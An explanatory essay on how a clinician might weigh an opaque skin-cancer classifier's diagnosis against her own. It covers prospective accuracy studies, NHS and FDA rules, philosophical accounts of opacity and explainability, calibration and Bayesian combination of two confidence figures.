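# Weighing an opaque AI diagnosis against a clinician's own judgment

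## What is the problem when a doctor and a diagnostic model disagree with equal confidence?

Diagnostic classifiers are programs that assign a medical image, such as a retinal scan or a photograph of a mole, to one of several diseases. Engineers build them by machine learning, in which the program adjusts itself until its answers match those in thousands of labelled examples. Some classifiers are now about as accurate as specialists at the narrow task of reading the image, and health services have begun to use them. A doctor who works with one will sooner or later get a diagnosis that differs from her own. How much weight she should give it is a question for statistics, medical ethics and epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief.

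In a case from the medical ethics literature, a clinician examines a patient's skin and concludes, with a confidence of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, that he has disease x. A classifier diagnoses the same patient with disease y, also with a confidence score of about 0.8. The clinician can keep her diagnosis, switch to the classifier's, or wake her superior at home, who may be annoyed if a good program has already given a clear answer.

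The classifier is opaque, meaning it returns a diagnosis and a number without reasons the doctor could check. If a colleague had diagnosed y, she would ask him what he saw, and one of them might notice a mistake.

### How a classifier arrives at its answer

Most dark spots on the skin are ordinary moles, called nevi (singular nevus). A few are melanoma, a cancer that spreads readily and kills more people than any other skin cancer. Doctors tell them apart with dermoscopy, in which they examine the spot through a lighted handheld magnifier that shows pigment and blood vessels below the surface. If they still suspect melanoma, they take a biopsy, removing all or part of the spot for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. Researchers generally use the pathologist's finding as the reference standard for scoring both doctors and machines.

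To train a classifier, developers collect photographs of lesions, often taken through a dermatoscope, and label each with a diagnosis. A computer stores each photograph as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. A neural network passes this grid through many layers of simple arithmetic, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and the last layer produces one raw score for each diagnosis on the list. A standard formula, softmax, then raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, so that the final scores add up to 1. Raw scores of 2.6 for melanoma, 0.8 for nevus and 0.1 for a harmless keratosis become 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07.

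During training, the program compares this output with the label and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the score for the correct answer. If the lesion is a melanoma, a melanoma score of 0.80 gives a penalty of 0.22, while a score of 0.10 gives a penalty of 2.3. The program then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to more photographs. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights and test the network on images it has not processed before.

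The network learns whatever regularities in the photographs reduce the penalty, without ever being given a description of what a melanoma looks like. The 0.80 is the output of a formula, so developers have to check separately whether lesions with that score turn out to be melanoma 80% of the time (calibration).

Andre Esteva and colleagues made the approach famous in 2017. They took a network already trained on 1.28 million everyday images and trained it further on skin lesions, as *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* recounts. It learned from a collection of 129,450 images to sort lesions into three broad groups with 72.1% accuracy, compared with 65.8% for dermatologists, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Salinas, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2024). Esteva's group did not release the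 data, so no one else could reproduce the result, as *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out.

A skin-lesion classifier usually receives one picture, sometimes with the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion. The clinician can also ask how long the mole has been there and whether it has bled, feel whether it is raised or hard, and read the medical history. She can compare the mole with the patient's others, since one that looks different from the rest is a warning sign. Her diagnosis and the classifier's are therefore based on different evidence. The extra information may help her get right a case that the classifier gets wrong, but it may also mislead her.

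### How often each of them is right

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a doctor or a model detects a disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases caught, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases correctly cleared. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is useful because a doctor who called every lesion a melanoma would have perfect sensitivity but zero specificity, and so a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

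Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* that software tends to score better on public image collections than it would in a clinic, because the collections are tidier. A prospective study, in which researchers gather cases as patients come in, is a better guide. For *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024) collected 1,910 lesions at eight German university hospitals between 2021 and 2023. Dermatologists had suspected melanoma in every lesion, and surgeons removed them all, so each one had a pathologist's diagnosis. The dermatologists recorded their own diagnoses while examining the patients in person.

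The software was ADAE, an open-source program that pools the outputs of 90 networks. Its developers had trained it on 58,457 lesions from public collections. Heinlein and colleagues gave it six photographs of each lesion. They ran it after collecting the images, so it could not sway the dermatologists. ADAE produces a score, so the researchers had to choose a cutoff above which a lesion would count as melanoma. They used one hospital's lesions to find a cutoff that would catch at least 85% of melanomas, then tested ADAE on the remaining 1,571 lesions.

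ADAE caught 602 of the 653 melanomas (sensitivity 0.922), and the dermatologists caught 479 (0.734). The dermatologists did better on the 918 other lesions, correctly clearing 760 (specificity 0.828) while ADAE cleared 618 (0.673). Balanced accuracy was 0.798 for ADAE and 0.781 for the dermatologists. The paper reports an extremely small p-value for that gap, but it seems to come from comparing 1,000 resamplings of the same lesions, which makes almost any difference look certain. The confidence intervals overlap, so it is safer to treat the two as nearly tied.

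For the clinician in the opening case, what matters more is who was right when the two disagreed. The paper also gives the number of lesions that at least one side got right, and subtraction does the rest:

| | Melanoma | Not melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 458 | 545 |
| Only ADAE right | 144 | 73 |
| Only the dermatologist right | 21 | 215 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 85 |

The dermatologist and ADAE disagreed on 453 lesions, or 29% of the total. The dermatologist was right about 236 of those and ADAE about 217. Someone who knew only that the two had disagreed would have had very little reason to trust one over the other.

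Confidence helps somewhat in deciding which diagnosis to trust. On lesions where the dermatologists gave their own diagnosis the lowest of five confidence ratings, their balanced accuracy was 0.508, no better than guessing, while ADAE's was 0.754. Where they gave the highest rating, theirs was 0.899 and ADAE's was 0.820. Heinlein and colleagues also sorted the lesions by ADAE's confidence and found a similar pattern. The software did worse than the dermatologists in its least confident group and better in its most confident. But neither breakdown isolates the cases where both were confident and disagreed.

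Other prospective studies also found similar accuracy for doctors and software. In *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 of them and found a balanced accuracy of 78.3% for AI and 77.4% for dermatologists. In the three studies that tested both prospectively on the same patients, AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity, the opposite of the German result. The choice of cutoff probably explains part of this difference. In another study of ADAE, researchers aimed for 95% sensitivity and got 96.8%, but specificity fell to 37.4%, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review.

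The clinician's experience also matters. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports that foundation models, a newer kind of system built by training a large network on broad data before adapting it to a task, outperformed less experienced clinicians but didn't match experts. A consultant's 0.8 confidence therefore deserves more weight against such a model than a novice's.

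### The products in use

The British health service (NHS) has gone furthest in letting software act by itself. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, gives each skin lesion one of seven labels, from benign to melanoma, based on photographs that staff take with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, allowed DERM's use for three years while hospitals gather more evidence. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and kept the recommendations.

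If DERM labels a lesion benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway, and if it labels the lesion cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that new sites consider having a clinician check the output at first, and recommends always doing so for patients with black or brown skin. Stanciuc's *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (2026) reported that by October 2026 DERM was live across 18 NHS trusts in South East England and could discharge patients without a dermatologist. Skin Analytics (2026) has announced a certified version that needs only a standard smartphone. When nobody reviews a benign label, a disagreement can't be noticed at the time, because no specialist has formed an opinion to compare with it.

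In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the AI system DERM for its first three months at a hospital trust in North West England. Among biopsied lesions, DERM had a sensitivity for cancer of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%, compared with 88.5% and 61% for dermatologists. It identified the exact disease in 28.6% of 318 biopsied lesions, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists. Human reviewers also referred four cancers that DERM had labelled benign.

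American rules keep the doctor in charge. *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) final order published in the Federal Register and effective in April 2026, eased the route to market for devices that help skin-cancer specialists judge suspicious lesions. Makers must show at least 90% sensitivity for lesions likely to spread, or justify a lower figure, and must show that doctors diagnose more accurately with the device than without it. The order rules out using the device as a standalone diagnostic or to confirm a diagnosis, and it lists overreliance on the output as misuse.

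A separate entry in the FDA's *Product Classification* covers devices that give a second read to physicians without specialist training. DermaSensor, a handheld optical probe for primary care, was the first AI-powered device the agency cleared for checking suspicious lesions, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA clears handheld, AI-powered optical probe to evaluate lesions for skin cancer*. The FDA's order contains no guidance for a doctor who disagrees with the device, and it doesn't require the device to show why it classified a particular lesion as it did.

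### Belief, action and justification

The clinician's problem combines three questions that can have different answers: what she should believe, what she should do, and what she can justify to other people.

Before the doctor saw the classifier's output, she gave disease x a probability of 0.8. To decide what to believe now, she needs to work out how much this new evidence should change that probability. She may well end up unsure, with neither x nor y above one half.

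What she should do depends on those probabilities and also on the cost of each mistake. In the German study there were 359 lesions that ADAE called melanoma and the dermatologist did not, and 144 of them, or 40%, were melanoma. The better bet on any one of them was that it was harmless. Leaving it in place would still have been reckless, since a missed melanoma can kill and an unnecessary excision leaves a scar. The dermatologists behaved accordingly: every lesion in the study came out, including those they had recorded as something other than melanoma. (The 40% applies to lesions that had already alarmed a specialist. Of all urgent skin-cancer referrals in the UK, NICE notes, only 6% turn out to be cancer.)

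Some apparent disagreements disappear when we separate how likely a diagnosis is from how to act on it. When a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM reports the more severe one. Earnshaw and colleagues give the example of a lesion that the algorithm rates 95% likely to be a benign nevus and 5% likely to be melanoma, and labels melanoma for safety. A dermatologist who calls the same lesion a nevus does not dispute those odds. Other disagreements remain, such as when the choice is between eczema and ringworm. The steroid cream that calms eczema can make ringworm worse, and no single cautious treatment covers both. The doctor has to find out which it is or get help from someone who can.

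The doctor may later have to account for her choice to the patient, her superior or a court. If she switches to the classifier's diagnosis and it is wrong, she can point to the classifier's record on other patients, but she can't say what about this patient indicated that diagnosis. If she keeps her own diagnosis and it is wrong, she'll have to explain why she set aside a classifier that is right about as often as she is. Either choice could have been reasonable on the evidence she had at the time. The choice that is easier to defend, perhaps following a classifier that the hospital bought and told her to use, may also be the one more likely to harm the patient.

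## In what sense is the model opaque, and is the doctor any less so?

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if there is some element of it that she doesn't know at that time and that matters to whether the result is justified.

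Opacity in this sense depends on who is asking and when. Humphreys notes that one mathematician may need to see a step before accepting a proof, while another considers the same step trivial. A dermatologist who has never read about ADAE, the program in the German melanoma study, doesn't know that it pools 90 networks or what photographs its developers trained it on. She can look both up, which would make the program a little less opaque to her.

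The model will still be opaque under the strict definition, since one missing element is enough. By that test, most hospital equipment would be opaque to most of the people who rely on it. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits clinical practice better.

Humphreys uses a stronger term, essential opacity, for a process that a person, by her nature, could never know in full. He thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computer runs through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to follow. The same is true of a neural network that does billions of multiplications to read one photograph.

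In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity. A company may keep its algorithm secret, the user may lack the technical training to follow it, or the algorithm may have a mathematical form that people can't follow even with full access and training. Regulators could end the secrecy by making companies disclose their code, weights and training data.

Education could make up for the lack of training, and not every dermatologist would need it. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel point out in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making* (2022) that a radiologist can diagnose from an MRI scan without being able to explain how the scanner works, as long as someone else can. Hospitals don't yet have technical staff who could explain medical AI in this way.

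Neither remedy makes the mathematics easier to follow. ADAE's developers published it, so secrecy is not an obstacle. But a dermatologist with a computer science degree could download all 90 networks and still be unable to explain why they classified a particular lesion as melanoma.

### What the weights leave out

A network small enough to work through by hand shows why. Suppose it receives only four numbers, the darkness of each quarter of a photograph on a scale from 0 to 1. For one lesion, these are 0.9 (top left), 0.2 (top right), 0.6 (bottom left) and 0.7 (bottom right). The network has two intermediate units, A and B. Each multiplies the four numbers by its own weights and adds the results, counting a negative total as zero.

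A = (2 × 0.9) − (1 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.6) − (1 × 0.7) = 1.2

B = −(1 × 0.9) + (3 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.7) = 1.0

The raw score for melanoma is 1.5 × A − 0.4 × B, which is 1.4. If the raw score for a nevus is always 0, softmax turns the two raw scores into a confidence score of 0.80 for melanoma.

The dermatologist now has all ten weights and can check every step. She can work out that the top left quarter added 3.06 to the raw score, while the other three together took away 1.66. But she wanted to know whether something about this lesion suggests melanoma. The weights and the arithmetic would be the same whether the darkness at the top left is uneven pigment, which is a warning sign, or a shadow or a surgeon's ink.

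A single weight doesn't mean much by itself either. If someone doubled all four weights leading into A and halved the 1.5 to 0.75, every number on that path would change, but the network would still give the same score to every possible photograph. A working classifier has millions of weights, so the dermatologist can also no longer trace the arithmetic.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal parts respond to and how they combine. Their best-known projects are on language models, the systems behind chatbots, rather than skin classifiers. The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, long aimed to explain a network's mechanisms fully. In a December post, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

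A complete account has proved difficult. The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A dermatologist probably shouldn't expect a full translation of her classifier's arithmetic into medical terms soon, but partial explanations, such as heat maps over the photograph, already exist.

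### What the dermatologist needs to know

The dermatologist may not know how the classifier works in general, why it called this lesion melanoma, or how reliable it is on lesions like this one. Only the last bears directly on how much weight to give its diagnosis. Kempt and colleagues imagine an oracle whose diagnoses are always correct. People would be curious about how it worked, but a doctor would have no practical need to find out before acting on its diagnosis. With the ten-weight network, by contrast, she knows exactly how it works and how it reached 0.80, but not how often such a score is right.

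She can also learn a lot about how reliable the model is without knowing how it works. Anyone can use the German study's figure of 40% for lesions that ADAE called melanoma and the dermatologist didn't. Holm (2023) uses the term Validation View for the position that such testing is enough to justify using an opaque system, and defends the opposing Explanation View.

Knowing how the model works, or why it gave a particular output, can still help her estimate its reliability. If she learns that the developers used few photographs of dark skin, she should trust it less with a black patient. The 40% is an average, and if she learns that ink on the skin raised this patient's score, she has good reason to think the average doesn't apply.

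### Is weak evidence the real obstacle?

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that scientists can come to understand something in the world by using a model they can't see into, provided they know at least the outline of how it works and have enough evidence connecting it to the thing it models. She thinks people blame opacity when the problem is a lack of such evidence, which she calls "link uncertainty".

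Her first example is a simulation by Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone. He laid out two types of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other type, he moved it to the nearest empty square. He repeated this until no coin had to move, and the board ended up segregated.

The lesson is the same whether someone runs the simulation with coins or on a computer, in any programming language. But the simulation showed only that segregation *could* arise this way. To explain any actual city, researchers needed evidence that people there move for such reasons, and some limited evidence became available two decades later.

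Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained one of them, Deep Patient, on the records of about 700,000 patients to predict which of 78 medical problems a patient will develop. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers guessed that doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the frequency of tests in a patient's record does little to indicate whether the patient has it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests.

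Another network predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it correctly identified which was which 91% of the time. Its makers hoped it would support a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it picked up were cultural, such as grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles. Sullivan concludes that the network gives no insight into why sexual orientations differ.

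The melanoma classifier from Esteva's group is her favourable case. Doctors already know a great deal about what melanomas look like, and they decide what to biopsy largely by appearance. She argues that the classifier can therefore help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, even though nobody can follow its calculations in detail. If three equally opaque networks can provide such different amounts of understanding, something other than opacity must explain the difference.

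The melanoma example supports less than the dermatologist would need. What doctors know about moles shows that a photograph can contain signs of melanoma, but not that this network uses them. It might have learned to respond partly to something else that is common in pictures of melanomas. Sullivan mentions a classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and says that heat maps can show that such models are unsuitable. Yet she reports no such check on the melanoma classifier. The check also works by making a model less opaque, so opacity does matter to someone trying to find out whether the network uses signs of melanoma. Sullivan's question also differs from the dermatologist's. She asks how models help us understand a disease, and says in a footnote that she means something broader than justifying a decision.

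She is still right that much of the missing evidence has to come from outside the network. She notes, for instance, that the classifier's developers trained it mainly on white skin and that it is unreliable on other skin tones. Knowing this would help a dermatologist with a black patient far more than a printout of the weights would.

### Can doctors explain themselves?

An experienced dermatologist often recognises a melanoma at a glance, much as people recognise a face, and may find it hard to say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of skill tacit knowledge. If a student asks the dermatologist to explain, she might mention an irregular pigment network and several shades of brown. She may not know whether those features led her to the diagnosis or whether she noticed them after she had made up her mind.

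Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard, because people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards, and the brain is largely a black box too. They quote a researcher's remark that a human credit checker is more likely to lend to a well-dressed young applicant than to an unshaven one. The checker would presumably give some other reason.

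Zerilli and colleagues object to the kind of rule that a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018. The committee thought it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions, even if that meant delaying the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that this would keep the technology out of the fields that could benefit most from it, while human decision-makers would be allowed to explain much less. The argument has spread in medical ethics, and *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review, lists it among the reasons for not requiring explanations by default.

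Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, as Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society. This might explain why the double standard seems natural.

Zerilli and colleagues want algorithms to come with explanations, and support a legal right to them. They think these explanations should resemble the ones people give each other. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and describe Mary, who stays in on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a home. Those reasons are enough to explain her choice without describing her neurons.

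Mary's case differs from a diagnosis, though. Her reasons make it sensible for her to stay in, but a reason for calling a lesion melanoma has to be evidence that it is melanoma, and a reason can sound sensible without being evidence. Zerilli and colleagues themselves distinguish between justifying an action and justifying a belief. Their argument concerns actions, and most of their examples come from courts and public administration. The dermatologist has to decide whether the lesion is melanoma before she can decide what to do about it.

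Kempt and colleagues compare AI's explanations with those doctors actually give, a standard they call relative explainability. They reject absolute explainability, the idea that AI must be explainable no matter what. Doctors use heuristics, rules of thumb that give up a little accuracy to save time, and rarely deduce a disease step by step from its symptoms. Their attention and training also affect their judgment. The medical profession accepts this, so it would be unfair to judge AI against an ideal that no doctor meets.

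Kempt and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI should meet a higher standard than doctors do. A doctor chooses her own shortcut, can abandon it if it seems to be failing, and can explain why she used it if asked, so she can fairly take responsibility for the result. They think she usually can't opt out of AI in the same way, because the software produces the data she bases her diagnosis on.

They propose that regulators deal with this before the software reaches the clinic. Regulators approve medicines mainly on their tested effects, even if no one fully understands the chemistry, and could certify software similarly, with something like a package insert for doctors and patients. But the argument about opting out is weaker when two diagnoses conflict, since the dermatologist has examined the patient and can set the classifier aside. It is stronger when DERM discharges patients and no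 dermatologist has formed a view.

### What a colleague can offer

Even if human experts can't fully explain themselves, a doctor usually has more to go on when a colleague disagrees with her than when a classifier does. Suppose he says melanoma, she asks why, and he points to a bluish-white patch at the lower edge of the mole. The patch may have played no part in his diagnosis, but she can still look for it, and if it is there, it is evidence of melanoma. If another doctor shaved off part of the mole last year, she can also tell him that, and he may withdraw his diagnosis, because a mole that grows back can look like melanoma.

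A skin classifier can't take part in a conversation like that. A language model that reads images can, but its written reasoning may leave out much of what produced the answer. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

The doctor also knows roughly how her colleague learned his trade, because she learned it the same way. She knows which harmless growths dermatologists tend to mistake for melanoma. She may know that he gets careless at the end of a long clinic, or that he missed a melanoma last month and has been overcautious since. She can therefore adjust how much weight she gives his opinion in a particular case.

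Classifiers can fail in ways that would be strange in a human colleague. Kempt and colleagues mention eye-scanning software that developers had tested in the laboratory but that had problems in practice because of something as minor as indoor lighting. An eye doctor would notice that the room was too dim and turn on a lamp.

Two dermatologists who learned from the same teachers may make the same mistake, and one's agreement would then reassure the other more than it should. A persuasive colleague can also talk a doctor out of a correct diagnosis. Some of a colleague's advantage over the classifier might disappear with time. Doctors know how their colleagues go wrong because they have worked alongside them for years. If a hospital kept a record of the classifier's mistakes, with the camera, lighting and patient's skin tone for each, its doctors could learn the classifier's weaknesses almost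 as well.

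## What do two equal confidence figures tell the clinician?

A record of past cases would also help the doctor judge how far to trust the classifier's confidence. In the opening case she and the classifier both report 0.8, but the two figures may not be equally strong evidence. She reached hers by putting a feeling of certainty on a scale, while the classifier computed its figure with the softmax formula. When either of them reports 0.8, they may be right more or less than 80% of the time.

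### What 0.8 should mean

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level, the share of correct diagnoses equals the confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, of which 80 should be right. Few cases have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group cases with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy.

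Suppose a classifier has diagnosed 1,000 lesions, and pathologists have found out what each one was:

| Average confidence in the bin | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

This classifier is overconfident in every bin. Researchers usually summarise such a table with the expected calibration error (ECE), an average of the gaps that gives more weight to bins with more cases:

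ECE = sum over all bins of (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share right − average confidence|

Here the stated confidence is off by an average of (0.1 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.10) + (0.3 × 0.15) + (0.4 × 0.10) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. A doctor looking at a score of 0.8 would be misled by more than the average, because the gap in that bin is 15 points.

A classifier can be well calibrated without being useful. If 10% of the lesions at a clinic are melanomas, a program that gave every lesion a 10% chance of being melanoma would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help a doctor tell which lesions are melanomas.

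In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks had become more accurate over the previous decade but worse calibrated. On one set of everyday photographs, a small network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A modern 110-layer network was right more often, but its confidence was much too high.

They traced the problem partly to the training penalty. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the penalty by becoming more confident about them. Raising the score for a correctly labelled melanoma from 0.80 to 0.99, for example, cuts the penalty from 0.22 to 0.01. The resulting scores suit the training images but are too high for new ones.

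Their remedy is temperature scaling. After training, developers divide all the raw scores by one number, T, before applying softmax. They choose the T that gives the lowest penalty on a set of cases they kept out of training. In the earlier example, raw scores of 2.6, 0.8 and 0.1 gave melanoma a confidence of 0.80. With a T of 1.6, the scores become 1.63, 0.50 and 0.06, and the confidence falls to 0.65.

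The order of the scores stays the same, so the diagnoses and their accuracy don't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. The method was still the main benchmark for a newer one in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023). Its weakness is that it adjusts every case with the same number, T. If a classifier is overconfident about old patients and underconfident about young ones, no single T will correct both.

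### Skin classifiers in new clinics

Recent skin classifiers can be fairly well calibrated on images like those their developers used. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.052 before temperature scaling, about half that of the classifier in the table.

Calibration tends to get worse when the images change. In *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer*, Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) audited ADAE, the program in the German melanoma study. They used 10,982 images from the international competition that ADAE won in 2020 and 603 from a later study at a New York cancer centre. They used a statistical test to look for any group of patients whose real risk differs from the score.

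In both collections, the test found some patients whose risk ADAE overstated and others whose risk it understated. The signal for overstatement was much stronger than the signal for understatement in the competition images, but the two were about equal in the New York collection. Apart from the score itself, the patient's age was most closely associated with the errors. The audit doesn't give the size of the errors in percentage points, so a doctor couldn't use it to correct a score of 0.8.

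ADAE also became worse at ranking lesions. In the competition images, a randomly chosen melanoma had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen lesion of another kind. In the New York images, the chance was 85%. At one hospital in the German study it was 78%, compared with 92% at the others combined. Heinlein and colleagues suggest that the hospital's older patients and larger, less pigmented lesions may explain the drop, though the hospital contributed only 66 lesions. They found no significant difference in ADAE's performance across the three camera setups in the test set.

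Less is known about dark skin. The New York collection had 22 lesions from patients with type IV skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest), and none from patients with type V or VI. Dominique and colleagues considered these too few to analyse. *CAMEO* (2026) used a classifier's internal measurements to compare 100 images of dark skin with the images that had trained it. It found that 37 of the 100 lay outside the range of the training images, against about 7% of a control set. Calibration measured on the training collection is a poor guide to what a confidence of 0.8 means for those 37.

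*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found that AI accuracy also tended to be lower on darker skin and fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphone pictures. *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a meta-analysis, cites a study of harmless lesions on the palms and soles of Black patients. With the cutoff set to catch 95% of melanomas, the software correctly cleared at most 4.3% of the harmless lesions.

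According to the same meta-analysis, melanomas make up 2–5% of the lesions dermatologists assess in practice, but 30–50% of most test collections. This mismatch affects patients of every skin colour. Its effect on a score of 0.8 is easiest to work out with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4.

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a test collection in which 40% of lesions are melanomas. Before anyone looks at the photograph, the odds of melanoma are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. If the score is 0.8, the photograph has raised the odds to 4, a factor of six. In a clinic where 4% of lesions are melanomas, the starting odds are only 0.042. Six times that is 0.25, a probability of 20%. So a score that meant an 80% chance of melanoma on the test collection means a 20% chance in the clinic, even if melanomas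 look the same in both places and so do harmless moles.

### How well do clinicians know their own accuracy?

Clinicians tend to be overconfident too. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) showed 50 photographs of skin conditions to 67 people: medical students, trainee dermatologists and board-certified dermatologists. For each photograph, participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 33% (a pure guess) to 100%.

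The certified dermatologists' confidence was on average 6.3 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The gap was 5.5 points for trainees and 14.8 for students. On the ten melanomas, participants were 69.2% confident on average and right 62.8% of the time.

If the clinician in the opening case is overconfident by about 6 points, her confidence of 0.8 corresponds to about a 0.74 chance of being right. This correction is rough because the participants had no medical history, no dermoscopic image and no patient to examine, and some photographs were very hard (on one, only 7% of answers were right). She may be better calibrated in her own clinic.

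A person can also be well calibrated on average but almost as confident in her wrong answers as in her right ones. Helm and colleagues measured the correlation between confidence and being right, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.35 for certified dermatologists, 0.23 for trainees and 0.07 for students. The certified dermatologists were also right 80% of the time on their quickest answers but only 50% on their slowest. A diagnosis the clinician reached quickly may therefore deserve more weight than one she reached slowly, even if her confidence in both is 0.8.

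The dermatologists in the German study, who were examining real patients, seem to have judged their own accuracy better. Their balanced accuracy rose with each step up the five-point confidence scale. But a rating of four out of five is not a probability, so nobody can tell whether those doctors were overconfident.

Other studies found a weaker link between confidence and accuracy. *Skin Cancer and Dermoscopy Training for Primary Care Physicians*, a small study of a training course, found that each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by only 1.34. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma* found that doctors were not always most accurate on the cases they rated as easy and felt sure about. A clinician who wants to know how often she is right when her confidence is 0.8 could write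 down her confidence before each biopsy and compare it with the results after a few hundred cases.

### Combining the two opinions

Suppose the clinician has done this, the hospital has done the same for the classifier, and both figures are calibrated for patients like this one. Suppose also that the patient must have either x or y. Then there is a simple rule for combining the two opinions.

It follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The theorem multiplies the odds for x by a factor that measures how much more likely the evidence would be if the patient had x than if he had y. Call this factor C for the clinician's evidence and M for the model's. Each of them started from the base rate and updated once:

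clinician's odds = base-rate odds × C

model's odds = base-rate odds × M

Now assume that the two opinions are independent given the disease. This means that among patients with x, the model is no more likely to go wrong on those the clinician gets wrong than on the rest, and the same holds among patients with y. Someone who had both pieces of evidence could then apply both factors:

combined odds = base-rate odds × C × M

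Since C is the clinician's odds divided by the base-rate odds, and M is the model's odds divided by the base-rate odds, this becomes:

combined odds for x = clinician's odds × model's odds ÷ base-rate odds

The division is there because both figures already include the base rate, and multiplying them together counts it twice.

The clinician's 0.8 for x is odds of 4. The model's 0.8 for y leaves 0.2 for x, or odds of 0.25. The result depends on the base rate and on whether the model's 0.8 is accurate:

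| Situation | Clinician's odds for x | Model's odds for x | Base-rate odds for x | Chance of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both calibrated, x and y equally common | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 50% |
| The same, but the model's 0.8 is right only 65% of the time | 4 | 0.54 | 1 | 68% |
| Both calibrated, x has a base rate of 10% | 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 90% |

In the last row, the combined chance of x is higher than the clinician's own figure, even though x is rare and the model gives y the higher probability. This is because the model's evidence also supports x. Before anyone examined the patient, y had a 90% chance. The model gives it only 80%, so the evidence from the photograph more than doubled the odds of x. The clinician's evidence was much stronger and multiplied the odds by 36. The two seem to disagree only because the model's evidence was too weak to overcome the base rate.

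Simply averaging the two figures would give 50% in both this case and the first. This is relevant to philosophers' recommendation to give equal weight to an equally reliable peer.

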